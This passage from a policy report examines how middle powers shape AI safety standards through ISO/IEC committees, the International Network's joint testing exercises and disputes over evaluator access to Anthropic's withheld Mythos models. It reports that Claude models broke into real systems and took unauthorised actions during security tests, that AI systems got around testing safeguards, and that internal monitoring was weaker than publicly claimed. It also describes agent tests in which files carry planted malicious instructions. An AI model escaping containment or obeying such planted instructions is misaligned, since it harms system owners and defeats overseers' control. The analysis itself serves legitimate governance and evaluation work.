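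In June 2026, 42119-8 was still an approved work item, and its scope as given by ISO had not changed since the proposal stage. It covers systems that take in text and produce text, and it builds on the unfinished red-teaming document. VietnamPlus' *Singapore pioneers standardisation of generative AI testing* reports that it also draws on Singapore's testing tools, including a kit called AI Verify. If the final text keeps those methods, Singapore will have done much what Britain did at ETSI. But the narrow scope may leave out AI agents, which browse websites, run programs and make purchases as well as answering questions.

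Korea has also tried to influence the broader agenda. In December 2025 its standards agency hosted a summit in Seoul with ISO, IEC and ITU, and the three organisations issued the Seoul Statement on AI standards. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* (2025) describes it as a commitment to standards that are inclusive and respect human rights. Tech.eu's *The Seoul Statement paves the way for European AI standards* describes its language as strikingly European. The Statement may help anyone who argues for such standards in a committee, but it does not assign SC 42 a specific document or deadline.

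### Europe's delayed standards

Of the three bodies, JTC 21 has the strongest link to law, since 31 of its 40 projects were due to become harmonised standards under the AI Act. Around 20 of SC 42's documents overlap with that programme, so a country that gets its wording into an SC 42 text may see it adopted in Europe too. Denmark provides JTC 21's secretariat, and the chair in late 2024 was German.

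The work is badly late. The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures intended to make the main standards available by the end of 2026. Small groups of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its public enquiry could be published without a separate final vote. Dropping that vote saves months, but it removes the last chance for a group of smaller countries to block a text.

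In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. A company that dislikes those duties can therefore benefit from slow committee work, even if it causes none of the delay.

Campaigners say companies have too much control over JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 members it counted came from companies or consultancies. Those 143 are a small part of a committee with more than 1,000 experts, and membership does not show whose text was adopted. Companies can also fairly argue that they employ many of the people who know how to build and test AI systems.

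The time participants can spend on standards may matter more than how many of them there are. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted well-paid company experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society volunteers who struggle to find five. A small country's national body could face the same problem if most of its experts are volunteers.

The Commission has influence in JTC 21 even though it has no vote there. It wrote the request, pays part of the bodies' costs and decides whether to cite the finished standards. It told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was involved "much more than usual". Two JTC 21 participants told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had also intervened in both JTC 21 and SC 42 when drafts conflicted with the AI Act. Hennessy and Mügge treat this account cautiously because they could not confirm it from documents. A Commission official they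 interviewed said that knowledge of the subject, not political pressure, wins arguments in a committee.

They also credit the EU with spreading the idea of "trustworthy AI", which an expert group advising the Commission promoted in 2019 and which later appeared in ISO documents. The EU probably made the term more popular. But SC 42 had set up its working group on trustworthiness in October 2018, before the EU's experts published their guidelines, so the idea cannot have come only from the EU.

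### How much of this concerns frontier models?

SC 42 published eight documents between October 2024 and September 2025, on subjects such as data quality, impact assessment and environmental sustainability. None deals specifically with frontier models. The one on unwanted bias covers systems that sort things into categories or predict a number (classification and regression), but not the open-ended text that chatbots produce.

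The newer projects, which include the risks of generative AI, the reporting of AI incidents and the testing documents from Korea and Singapore, are somewhat closer to frontier AI safety. SC 42's plans also include data management for AI agents within a year. One working group lists artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work, as a possible topic in five years or more. That is slow compared with AI companies, which release new models every few months.

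JTC 21's standards are mainly for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU handles general-purpose models through a separate Code of Practice. JTC 21's standards could still affect a frontier developer whose model is part of a high-risk system, but they were not designed to test the model for dangerous capabilities.

General standards can apply to frontier developers too. Anthropic, for example, is certified to the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. However, SC 42 has weak links with the people who test frontier models. The 25 organisations with the closest form of liaison include MLCommons, the OECD and the European Commission, but no frontier developer and no government AI safety institute. Developers can take part through national bodies instead, so their absence from the list doesn't show that they are uninvolved. But Roberts and Ziosi found that links with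 the institutes appeared weak.

### Should the committees leave the frontier to others?

Roberts and Ziosi of Oxford propose that ISO and IEC leave "leading-edge" specifications, such as detailed tests of new models, to faster institutions.

Newer organisations could replace ISO and IEC entirely, as the IETF did for most internet standards. But AI companies have less reason than internet companies to agree on standards without outside pressure, and ISO and IEC have links to governments and certification schemes that can apply that pressure.

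The other option was for ISO and IEC to use their fast-track procedures more. Roberts and Ziosi expect this would weaken the search for consensus, which is the main strength of these bodies.

The proposal fits what has happened so far. Britain succeeded with established security practices, and Korea's overview of testing already leaves the benchmarks to MLCommons. The evidence is narrower than the conclusion because the interviews centred on fairness, but safety tests would face the same problem of speed.

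The proposal would probably reduce the influence of many smaller states. Ireland's vote in SC 42 counts as much as America's, and its experts can chair a working group. Ireland would have no national vote in a consortium, so its government would depend on whichever Irish companies or universities joined. Government institutes are more promising for a middle power that can afford one, because it can hire the staff and decide what they test. These institutes still need developers to give them access to models.

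## How much influence do they have over how frontier models are tested?

Ten governments compare their methods of testing AI models through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Nine of the ten members are middle powers or the EU, and they have done most of the work in the Network's joint tests. But the Network's first written guidance is voluntary and builds on an American draft.

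### Who belongs, and how do they agree?

The Network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Most take part through an AI safety institute, a government body that tests AI models or studies how to test them. The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, members confirmed its new name and mandate after meeting in San Diego in December 2025.

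The United States, which hosted that meeting, had already taken "safety" out of the name of its institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so it may have wanted the Network to do the same. But Britain had also renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in early 2025, so the change probably suited more than one member.

The Network doesn't seem to have published any voting rules or terms of reference. Its members publish what they agree on and list the rest as open questions. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight areas of consensus and five open questions. One open question is how flexible a template for test reports should be, which participants in San Diego could not agree on.

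Under this arrangement, a member can probably keep a point out of a joint text by disagreeing with it, much as a single state can in some ITU procedures, but it can't stop the others from publishing the point themselves. Britain has some extra influence in 2026 because, as the Network's coordinator, it leads the work of turning discussions into guidance. Neither Britain nor the Network can require a developer, or even another member's institute, to use that guidance.

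### Three joint tests

The members have run three joint testing exercises, mainly to compare methods rather than to rank models.

| | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Lead countries | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models in each of two strands |
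| Subject | Maths, reading, general knowledge | Response to harmful requests | Agents: fraud, data leaks, hacking |
| Languages | 14 in one of the tests | 10 | 9 for fraud and data leaks |

*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) also names Japan as one of the leaders of the third exercise.

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes separately gave the same model the same tests. On school maths problems, Singapore initially measured 89.9% accuracy and the United States 96.4%. The teams shared their code and found that the gap came from differences in how their software extracted the model's answers and how much text it let the model write while reasoning. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

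A second gap, on a reading test that included unanswerable questions, came from the American team's deliberate choice to spend more time on its instructions and ask the model to reason step by step. The team measured a score of 82.7, compared with 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). If a law required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80 on this test, the same model would need them in the United States but not in Britain or Singapore. Governments therefore have a practical reason to agree on how to measure a capability before they agree on a limit.

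The second exercise tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in other languages. It used about 700 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Participants translated the prompts into nine languages. Singapore ran the models, and the institutes reviewed the answers in languages their staff or partners knew.

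Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though every language stayed within about 10–15% of the English result. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. Middle powers organised the exercise, but most of the test material came from others. Japan's National Institute of Informatics supplied 48 of the prompts, and the other 651 came from the MLCommons consortium and a Meta project.

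### What the test of agents added

The third exercise was the largest, and it was the closest to current concerns because it tested agents. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In some tasks, the user asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user's request was harmless but a file contained a malicious instruction. Others were ambiguous, for example because two possible recipients of a message had the same name.

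*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model passed about 46% of these tasks on average across the languages and the other about 23%. These figures partly measure competence, since an agent that couldn't operate a tool and so failed an ambiguous but harmless task was counted as failing the safety test. Each language had only 156 tasks and a single run, so a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

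One model did about eight points better in Farsi than in English on tasks involving sensitive information. The Canadian institute, which analysed the Farsi runs, found that this was because the model was worse at carrying out the malicious instructions, not because it was more careful. The institute therefore expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. An institute that could read only the scores would probably have concluded that the model was more careful in Farsi.

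This is an advantage for a network of many countries. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the exercise and had people assess the Kiswahili results, while France and Korea tried variations on the test design. The participants also found that AI judges, which score answers automatically, were unreliable and, in most languages, too lenient. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports average disagreement with human reviewers of about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other.

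Britain led the strand on hacking. Its institute worked with the EU AI Office and Australia to test two open models on 119 security puzzles from two benchmarks. The choice of benchmark affected success far more than any setting the testers changed. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, made almost no difference. Faults in the test environment were more serious. A keyword search found signs of them in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

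Seah and colleagues' analysis shows that more randomness in the output hurt the model they call E and had little effect on F, but their list of best practices reverses the two, and UK AISI's summary repeats the error. The advice to adjust settings for each model still holds, but anyone who relied on the summary would draw the wrong conclusion about E and F.

The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, though CAISI supplied the version of one hacking benchmark that the testers used. So the other members could organise a large exercise without the United States, at least with models that were easy to obtain. All the models they named had open weights, so the testers did not need developers to give them access.

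### Whose ideas are in the guidance?

The Network moved quickly on its written work in 2026, and the United States was the first to have a draft ready. On 30 January its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, published NIST AI 800-2 for comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary advice on choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI based the draft partly on its work with leading American AI organisations.

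Two weeks later, the Network published its consensus, which covers eight fairly general areas. Evaluators should have a clear objective, explain their methods so that others can repeat the test, check the quality of their results, and state how uncertain they are. Most specialists would have accepted these points without a network. A more distinctive point is that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, which was the main subject of the second exercise and part of the third.

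The American government claimed much of the credit. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the Network and presents the consensus as reflecting many of CAISI's "ongoing efforts", including the January draft. NIST also promises that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. The British account of the same consensus credits no single member.

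The American claim has some basis, since CAISI hosted the San Diego talks and had the most developed text. The claim is stronger for the guidance that followed in July, when members met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. That guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), names NIST AI 800-2 as the most notable work it builds on and refers readers to it about ten times. The members do not say who wrote each passage, but their citations give a rough idea of where the material came from.

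| Member | Material that the July guidance uses or cites |
| --- | --- |
| United States | Three principles for designing a test: comparability, realistic conditions and cost control. Advice on models that cheat |
| United Kingdom | A method for getting a model's best performance without distorting the final score. The Inspect software |
| UK and US together | A paper on analysing the logs of a test |
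| Singapore | A starter kit for testing business applications. The Moonshot software |
| EU | The requirements for valid and reproducible tests in its Code of Practice for general-purpose models |

The British contribution is probably the most practical. An evaluator who keeps adjusting instructions until a model does well may end up with instructions that suit only those questions. UK AISI's method avoids this by dividing the questions into three sets. The evaluator explores with a handful, adjusts the instructions on perhaps 70–80%, and uses the remaining 20–30% only once, for the final score. The guidance also uses the British term for this work, "capability elicitation", whereas NIST calls it "performance optimisation".

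The other members' contributions are harder to find. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) confirms that Australia contributed but doesn't identify which parts. The members recommend checking AI judges against human reviewers, which fits the lesson of the joint exercises, but the bibliography lists none of the exercise reports. Language was one of the eight areas of consensus and the subject on which the smaller members had done the most work, yet the guidance, the first detailed text, gives no advice on testing in different languages.

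The United States, the strongest member of the Network, had the same advantage there that Britain had at ETSI, which was arriving with a nearly complete text. The middle powers may not have minded, because they had little to lose from a sound American description of how to run a test. CAISI and UK AISI had also been working together since the first exercise, so each may have influenced the other. NIST AI 800-2 does not seem to be final yet, so other governments' experience could still affect the text.

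### What the guidance leaves out

The July guidance is mainly for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic scoring. It covers multiple-choice questions and longer written answers. It does not cover how to build a new test or interpret results. It also excludes red teaming, studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a particular way.

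Agents are largely excluded too, although members note that many of the same practices apply to them. This is a serious limit for frontier safety, because a multiple-choice test can show whether a model knows how a cyberattack works, but not whether an agent can complete one over several days. The members advise evaluators of frontier models to check whether a test is "saturated", meaning the best models score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them.

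They plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Meanwhile, three middle powers have published their own answers to open questions from February:

- Singapore discusses how to test a complete AI system instead of the model alone.
- Canada argues for as much openness as possible about methods, while withholding dangerous details such as data on biological weapons.
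- France advises evaluators with little money or time to start with a quick test and go further only if the result could affect a decision.

The Canadian paper, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, lists the safety unit of the EU AI Office as a fourth author in the series, but does not list the United States. If the Network uses these papers for its next guidance, the middle powers will have supplied the first draft this time.

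### Has Inspect become a de facto standard?

Britain may have more influence through its software than through the Network's documents. In 2024, UK AISI released Inspect, an open-source toolkit for testing AI models. It sends tasks to a model, lets the model use tools, scores the answers and keeps a log. Two evaluators who use Inspect can exchange tests and read each other's logs even if no standards body has approved a common format.

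Evaluators outside the British government also use Inspect. METR, which produces the time-horizon estimates, moved its tests from its own software to Inspect in early 2026. In the Network's third exercise, the hacking strand converted each model's messages and tool calls into Inspect's format, so the EU AI Office and Australia worked with it too. This is good evidence that specialist evaluators commonly use Inspect, but there seems to be no public count of its users, or of the frontier developers that rely on it for their own safety tests.

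Inspect also has a competitor inside the Network. Singapore used Moonshot, its own open-source toolkit, for the second exercise and for the fraud and data-leak tests in the third. The first exercise used both toolkits, partly to learn how to make them work together. The July guidance lists both as examples and requires neither, so calling Inspect the Network's standard would go too far.

Even where everyone uses Inspect, Britain gains only limited influence. Its maintainers choose the default settings, and the first exercise showed that small technical choices can change a score by more than five points. But users can change the defaults or copy the code and develop it separately. They also decide which abilities to test and what to do about a bad result.

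### What safety institutes were expected to do

Before the Network's first meeting, Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, argued that these institutes were well placed to help write standards. They have technical staff, the authority of a government, and contacts with both foreign institutes and domestic companies. Fort compared three groups of countries that might work together:

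| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, perhaps with those signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

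The Network is closest to the first group. It also includes Kenya, while Germany and Italy, which signed the declaration, take part only through the EU. Fort was right about its speed. Members went from the San Diego meeting to finished guidance in about seven months, while even the shortest ISO schedule takes 18 months. This was partly because the Network had an American draft to work from, covered a narrow subject, and did not need formal approval from dozens of national bodies.

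Fort expected too much agreement on safety thresholds. The Seoul signatories were supposed to have similar values and tolerance for risk, but the Network has published nothing on how much dangerous capability is acceptable. In February it was still undecided whether evaluations should use risk models, which explain how a capability could lead to real-world harm. Without some agreement on that, it is hard to say what score should cause concern. So far, work on measurement has come before the setting of limits, as it did in telecom.

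Fort's low rating for legitimacy also still seems fair. Kenya is the only African member, and China, India and Brazil are not members. A method that ten governments agree on may be technically sound, but a Chinese developer has little reason to treat it as an international standard.

The Network does not seem to have issued further guidance between August and early December 2026. But it gained some political support in November, when the signatories of the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) recognised that it could help make test methods and results more comparable.

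Some members have also begun working in smaller groups. On 13 October Britain and Canada agreed to develop compatible standards for AI security and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) does not mention the Network. It provides for sensitive reports to go through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Britain and Canada can probably share details of dangerous capabilities more freely this way than among all ten members. If they develop a common method, they could bring it to the Network as a finished draft, as CAISI did in January.

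## What takes the place of patents in frontier AI?

The nearest thing to a standard-essential patent in frontier AI is probably access to unreleased models. Only the developer can let someone examine a model before release, and evaluators can't get the same information elsewhere. Patents matter much less, because AI safety standards mostly describe tests and procedures that people can carry out in more than one way. But withholding a model mainly shuts out the people who want to assess it, whereas Motorola could use its GSM patents against companies that wanted to sell phones.

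### Can a company patent a safety test?

Telecom standards involve an unusual number of patents. JD Supra's *Disclosures of Essential Patents to SDOs* calls 3GPP's standards the most patent-intensive in information and communications technology. In *Harness AI Patent Tools to Support SEP License Decision Making*, LexisNexis, which sells patent-analysis software, counts more than a million declared patents in the cellular sector, although many turn out not to be essential.

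It is unclear whether anyone has declared a patent essential to an AI safety or testing standard. ISO and IEC publish the declarations they receive but do not check them, so their databases may list patents that aren't essential and omit ones that are. A ranking of companies by AI patents would help even less, because a company could own thousands of patents on training and running models without owning any that a tester has to use.

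A radio standard creates essential patents because it requires every manufacturer to use the same technique. A testing standard usually specifies what evaluators should find out and how they should report it, but leaves much of the technique to them. For example, guidance on red teaming can require testers to plan their attacks without requiring any particular attack, so if someone patented one attack, testers could use another.

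Patent law adds obstacles. European law excludes business methods and computer programs "as such", and American courts reject patents on abstract ideas, so a management process such as recording who approved a release would be hard to patent. A new technique for reading a model's internal state might qualify, but its owner would struggle to find out who was using it, because evaluators work on their own computers and don't have to sell anything that contains it. A phone patent is much easier to enforce, since anyone can buy a phone and take it apart.

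The AI standards most exposed to patents are interfaces, such as the format for recording where an image came from. A report on the Japan Patent Office website makes a similar distinction. It discusses patent pools for connectivity standards such as 5G, but the problem it raises with AI governance standards is the cost to small companies of complying with several overlapping ones.

### What can someone withhold from an evaluator?

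Evaluators need several things besides permission to use a test, and some are much easier to replace than others.

| Resource | Who holds it | Can an evaluator replace it? | Can the holder keep others out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unreleased models | Developers | No | Yes |
| Incident and capability data | Developers | Partly, with public cases and new tests | Yes |
| Computing power | Cloud companies and developers | Usually, by renting it | Rarely |
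| Benchmarks | Consortia, evaluators and developers | Yes, given time and money | Only if the tasks are secret |
| Skilled evaluators | Evaluation firms, institutes and developers | Slowly, by training more | Partly, by hiring them |

A government institute can probably afford the computing power for testing, but it can't buy access to a model that the developer won't share. In a test like the Network's hacking exercise, which has 119 puzzles, a model given ten attempts at each puzzle and up to 5 million tokens per attempt would use at most about 6 billion tokens. That would cost around $60,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Tests that run for days will cost more, but an institute can budget for them.

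A benchmark's owner can keep the tasks secret, which also stops developers from training on them. A patent can last 20 years, but the benchmark owner's advantage may be much shorter, because a benchmark is of little use once the best models solve most of it. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark built with the research group Epoch AI, in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. Agents could already complete some tasks that would take people weeks.

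Skilled evaluators are harder to replace. This summer Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The same outside partner built the tests in all four cases, so one supplier's mistake affected several evaluations. Some of the expertise is in middle powers. Faculty, which will lead Accenture's evaluation work at Anthropic, began as a London start-up, and Accenture has its headquarters in Dublin. However, neither the British nor the Irish government can tell those evaluators what to examine.

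### Who could examine Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it thought the model's skill at finding security flaws could lead to large-scale cyberattacks. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing to let selected organisations use the model to secure their software. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the inner circle was 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and another 40 organisations received access. Britain was already running its own tests, while authorities in the EU knew very little about the model.

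The EU's existing relationship with Anthropic was not enough to get access to Mythos. Anthropic had signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* reports that the AI Office had held regular technical meetings with the company since August 2025. The Commission still spent weeks asking for access without success, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. The same article reports that OpenAI was sharing its own cybersecurity model with the AI Office. That was useful, but the Commission couldn't learn from OpenAI's model what Mythos could do.

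It was also unclear whether EU law applied. The law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* notes that the AI Act covers models on the European market and AI output used in the EU. It is uncertain whether that includes a model that is blocked in Europe but used to attack European computers. CMS also thinks Anthropic could probably rely on an exemption for pre-market testing.

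Britain may have got access first because UK AISI had experienced testers who already worked with Anthropic. It may also have helped that UK AISI couldn't fine the company, although OpenAI's decision to work with the AI Office suggests that a regulator's powers need not prevent cooperation.

On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Glasswing. *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026) reported that Commission officials had visited San Francisco the week before to negotiate, and that ENISA was still discussing the conditions. On 2 June, Anthropic confirmed that it would add 150 organisations, including ENISA, in about 15 countries, according to CPO Magazine.

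Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The order did not explicitly mention Mythos Preview, and Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that some Glasswing participants kept access to it, though apparently not ENISA. The government later lifted the restrictions. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) treats the episode as evidence of how much other countries depend on Washington for frontier AI. It also means that Anthropic can't guarantee a foreign government lasting access to its models.

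Britain's access was not secure either. In September Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). UK AISI had previously received models at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and Anthropic had changed its safeguards in response to the institute's findings. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at the time, but that doesn't fully explain the decision, because Anthropic had let UK AISI test Mythos 5 under a similar restriction.

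A few weeks before the release, UK AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. Anthropic then paused some outside security tests while it tightened containment, which may be why UK AISI did not get to test the new model. Nothing in Ticong's account suggests that Anthropic was punishing UK AISI for the report. But an institute that knows it could lose access has a reason to be careful about what it publishes, whatever the company intends.

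UK AISI could still test Fable 5.1 after its release, since Fable shares an underlying model with Mythos 5.1. But Fable blocks some work that Mythos allows, so those tests would reveal more about the safeguards than about what the model can do without them.

### What did METR learn from the withheld evidence?

A developer can also share evidence with evaluators and withhold much of it from everyone else. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted risk report and gave METR the internal version. The public *Risk Report* (2026) argues that safeguards would probably stop many kinds of serious harm by models used inside the company, and includes a long appendix on monitoring.

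In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards and alignment training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

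Someone who read only the public report could have reached the right overall verdict for the wrong reason. That would matter in a standards committee, which could reasonably recommend similar monitoring to other developers if good monitoring keeps the risk low. But if the risk is low only because the models are not capable enough yet, the protection will disappear as they improve.

The October review was fairly limited because it relied only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had much deeper access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reports that Anthropic justified its heavy redactions to that assessment by saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a serious concern, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders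 can't tell which motive mattered more.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. If a standard required extra precautions at a factor of two, a regulator with only the public version would not know how close the company was to that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found the risk from the July models low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

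A developer can also discover things it missed when it prepares evidence for outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an initial scan of about 141,000 test transcripts found three of the four break-ins. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the scan had missed, which contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found no other cases as serious. An outside evaluator could not have done this search alone, because Anthropic held the transcripts.

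### What would a duty to grant access contain?

A FRAND promise doesn't make a company reveal a secret, because the patent is already public. Access to an unreleased model is more intrusive, and every additional evaluator could leak the model or learn how to misuse it. A similar duty for AI would therefore have to limit who could claim access:

| | FRAND promise | Possible access duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
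| Who can claim it | Anyone who implements the standard | Evaluators with proven skill, independence and security |
| What they get | A licence to the essential patents | The model before release, with and without safeguards, and the data behind the safety claims |
| Price | A reasonable royalty | At most the cost of providing access |
| Discrimination | Worse terms for a similar licensee | Refusing one institute while admitting an equally qualified one |
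| Withdrawal | The promise is irrevocable | Only after a breach of security or confidentiality |
| Disputes | Courts or an agreed expert | A neutral expert with a short deadline |

Under these terms, Anthropic could still have kept Mythos Preview from the public. But it would have had to show why the AI Office was less qualified than UK AISI, perhaps because the office had weaker security or fewer testers.

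The duty would also need rules on publication, which patent licences don't have to cover. For the November work, METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. A stricter rule could let another qualified institute read the redacted passages and check METR's conclusions.

Vague terms would cause trouble, as they did in the long dispute between Apple and Optis over a FRAND licence. AI evaluators have much less time. METR's two reviews of the August report came out 97 and 113 days after 15 July, the date of the models they covered. That is about as long as frontier models' time horizons now take to double. An evaluator might therefore need interim access during a dispute, much as English courts have supported interim patent licences. A neutral expert could then settle the dispute. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property,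 already provides experts to settle disagreements about whether a patent is essential, and their decisions can be binding or non-binding.

### Which existing promises come close?

Anthropic's agreement with METR has several of these features. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR evaluators began working inside Anthropic in October, with access much like an employee's, and that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Under a pledge like that, each company can still choose which ones it works with.

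Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This shows that direct competitors can accept the same evaluator, but the exercise was a month-long pilot and no Chinese developer took part.

Critics doubt that voluntary arrangements can restrain a company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority is the most serious in the comparison with patents, since a FRAND promise is useful mainly because the patent owner can't withdraw it.

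Funding is also a problem. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, although it would prefer pooled or government funding, and Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Accenture therefore has two commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the company it is evaluating.

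Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. A middle power with an experienced institute could draft them without having a frontier developer of its own. But access wouldn't solve the scientific problem Cotra raises in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She warns that there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and that opaque judgments are a poor basis for safety standards. If evaluators see more but can publish only their verdicts, other experts can't learn much from their methods.

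The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty, because it lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them, including their source code. These powers took effect only in August 2026, after the dispute over Mythos Preview, and may not cover a model that its developer keeps off the European market.

Standards bodies have a weaker option. ETSI can stop work on a standard when a patent owner refuses to license, and an AI standards body could similarly refuse to certify a model that no independent evaluator had examined. This would put pressure only on a developer that needed the certificate.

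## Can a coalition of middle powers make a safety standard binding?

Middle powers can make a safety standard binding on a frontier developer only if they control something the developer wants, which is usually access to their market. The EU already uses market access this way through its AI Act. Two other groups of governments called for common standards and independent testing in autumn 2026, but they set no deadlines and created no legal duties.

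### What leaders asked for in September

Norway and Finland led the first effort. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text of 21 September and the names of 22 leaders and ministers, who represented 20 countries and the European Commission. Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa were among the countries. The leaders pointed to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. They made three requests:

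- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

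The leaders committed their own governments to very little. The second request applies to them most directly, but it has no date. They addressed the request for "mandatory" testing to companies, which can change their own protocols whenever they like. Only a legislature or regulator could make testing mandatory in the usual sense.

By the next day 21 countries had signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not. Germany was the only one of the world's seven largest economies that had signed.

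### What the Paris signatories promised

France, Britain and Japan did sign the second text, the Paris Declaration, which came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. The list of signatories changed quickly. The copy from the Prime Minister of Canada has six states and ten companies, while the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, has nine of each:

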